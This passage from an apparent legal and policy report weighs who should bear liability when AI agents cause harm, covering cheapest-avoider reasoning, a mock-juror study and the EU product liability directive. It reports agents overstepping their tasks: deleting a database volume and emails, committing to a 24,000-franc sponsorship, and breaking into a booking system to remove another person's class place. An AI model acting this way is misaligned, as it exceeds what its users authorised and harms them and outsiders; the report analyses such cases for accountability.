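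Dividing responsibility can also mean that no one prevents the harm. Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* describes two parties who could each prevent an explosion and expect to split the liability evenly. If the damage would be $100,000 and either could prevent it for $60,000, each compares $60,000 with its $50,000 share and does nothing. A report that names five responsible parties could have the same effect.

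### Developers or deployers?

Economists and lawyers who write about accidents often work in the opposite direction from the prediction rule. They first identify who could have prevented the accident, then decide what to call the cause. According to *Causation and Forseeability*, a survey of the field, an injurer and a victim are both necessary causes of most accidents, so causation alone can't settle who should pay. Calabresi's solution was to treat the party that could have avoided the accident most cheaply as the legal cause.

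Several writers think the developer is usually the one who could have prevented the harm. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can spread the cost through their prices. Outsiders can rarely detect or repair a defect in such a complex system. Gabison and Xian largely agree but point out that developers can't foresee how customers will use an agent and won't want to accept a risk they can't measure. They expect contracts to settle much of who bears that risk once courts and legislators have clarified the default rules.

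These arguments usually treat "the developer" as one company. Herbosch combines the companies that supply an agent into a single party for simplicity. In the PocketOS case, that would merge Anthropic and Cursor and leave out Railway. The argument supports holding suppliers responsible, but it doesn't identify which one.

The argument that deployers could have prevented the harm starts from their choice to use an agent. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that even a poor tool does little harm to someone who relies on it carefully. A deployer could avoid nearly all harm by checking every output, but then the agent would hardly save any work. The deployer is the one who knows how much harm an error would do and how much checking is worthwhile. If deployers bear their own losses, they have a reason to choose the right amount of checking. Gabison and Xian add that deployers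 can be negligent in selecting or supervising an agent.

This works only if deployers understand the risk, and Herbosch accepts that their responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed decision. By that standard, Cline, which ignored a warning about its own project, deserves more of the responsibility than PocketOS.

Neither side of this argument needs to know the origin with certainty. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior says a court can reasonably infer fault if a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the underlying data. Lior thinks the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear the main responsibility. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on these companies under current law, so victims would have to prove negligence.

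Courts can also award partial damages when the cause is uncertain. When a doctor's mistake may or may not have changed the outcome, some courts award the patient's loss multiplied by the probability that the mistake caused it. Herbosch suggests doing the same for AI. In the imitation of the inbox incident, the agent deleted emails in 37 percent of sessions where the summary had dropped the user's rule and in 8 percent where the rule survived. If those rates applied to Yue's agent, losing the rule would account for about 78 percent of the risk, and whoever was at fault for losing it would pay that share of the damage. The figures are rough and come from a different model, but the method doesn't require anyone to decide on a single cause.

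Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, instead classifies failures by the point at which the agent left the task its user had authorised, using the log as evidence. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship fell outside the task, although arranging access was part of it. This is easier to establish than an origin, because nobody has to determine what the model had learned. But it still describes the agent's conduct, so it has the same weakness as a guide to prevention. Knowing that the PocketOS agent left its task when it picked up the token doesn't help anyone identify Railway's missing delay.

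### How mock jurors divide the blame

In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested how ordinary people divide fault for harm involving generative AI (*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*). They asked 199 people in the United States to each judge two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The study uses "deployer" to mean the company that supplied the AI system, so the term covers both the model developer and the agent maker as this report defines them.

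The participants divided the fault three times:

1. They shared it among the victim, the supplier, the user and the AI system itself.
2. They learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and they shared it among the other three.
3. They learned the legal rules for turning fault into money and divided the fault again, with a calculator showing what each party would pay.

At first, 36 percent of participants who passed a reading check blamed the AI system in at least one case. When the AI was removed, much of that blame went to parties other than the company that supplied the system. One participant initially assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the supplier, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the supplier's share fell to 30 percent, while the victim's rose to 25 and the user's to 45.

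In 71 (73 percent) of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user. Part of this is arithmetic, since the other three shares have to grow to replace the AI's. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, blame still moved towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments (27 percent).

These shares can decide what a victim receives. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant who was at fault. Suppose a victim who lost $100,000 was 1 percent at fault, a rich company 1 percent and a poor user 98 percent. The victim could collect $99,000 from the company. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this rule for people and companies that deploy or use generative AI carelessly, partly because jurors rarely seemed to change their findings to influence the payout. After learning about a rule with a sharp threshold,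 participants changed their findings enough to cross it in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned about rules without one. The recommended rule wouldn't help a victim who is assigned all of the AI's share of the blame, as happened in 23 judgments.

Participants in the study also said whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it, and had been able to prevent it. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more of a duty or ability to prevent the harm received at least as much fault 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. So people do connect blame with prevention, but the study doesn't show whether they consider the cost of prevention, because participants weren't told what each precaution would have cost.

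In the data-loss case, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups, and participants assigned the victim 41 percent of the fault on average. They might have blamed PocketOS to a similar degree, since it kept its backups in the volume that the agent deleted. A jury could reasonably blame PocketOS for keeping them there, even though Railway could protect far more people with one change.

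### What the new EU rules ask

The European Union's revised rules on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product, how it works with other products, whether it keeps learning after its release and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements.

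This test concerns whether the product was safe, not why it was unsafe, so a victim doesn't have to prove where the failure originated. Suppose an agent deletes someone's family photos. The owner would normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss. If the technology makes proving this excessively difficult, a court must presume whichever of these the owner has shown to be likely, and the company can then try to rebut it. The Directive also includes some protection against hindsight, because a later, better version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective.

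When several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek to recover money from the others. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce a company's liability for a defective product, though the victim's own carelessness can.

Something like the origin becomes important at this last stage. The supplier of a defective component can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the product maker's instructions. If a model is such a component, its developer would want to show that the harness was at fault and the agent maker would want to show that the model was, but the victim can be paid before that dispute is resolved.

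Few of the nine cases would qualify even if they had happened in the EU after the start date. The Directive compensates people, not companies, and it covers lost data only if nobody used it for professional purposes. This excludes the databases of SaaStr and PocketOS. The Directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business, which might exclude OpenClaw.

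A proposed AI Liability Directive might have filled some of these gaps, but the EU withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after recent incidents with agents. In October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that European lawmakers disagree about whether to bring liability rules back.

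### When the agent harms someone else

In most of these cases, the person or company harmed had chosen to use the agent. Axios reports a small exception from Australia. A user told his AI agent to find him a place in a full fitness class, and the agent reportedly broke into the booking system and removed someone who already had a place.

On that account, the most likely origin is flawed learned generalisation, since a careful clerk would have joined the waiting list or reported that the class was full. It isn't adversarial compromise as defined here, because the agent was working for its user and nobody had turned it against him, though from the fitness company's side the agent was the attacker. Under the prediction rule, the model developer would be the party that could have prevented the harm. The company that runs the booking system might have been able to fix the hole more easily for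 everyone who books through it, but the report doesn't explain how the agent got in, so the case stays uncoded.

The person who lost the place couldn't have prevented the loss. The argument for leaving losses with deployers doesn't apply to them, because they never decided to rely on an agent. Contracts don't help much either, because, as IMDA notes, people outside a contract generally can't enforce its protections. The EU's Directive wouldn't help, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not a missed class.

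Strict liability is easier to defend here than for PocketOS. Its main drawback in Shavell's example was that victims stopped taking care, but this victim could not have taken any precautions. The drawback still applies to the booking company, which was also a victim and could have secured its system. Always making the agent's side pay would compensate the person who lost the place, but it would weaken the company's reason to fix the security flaw.
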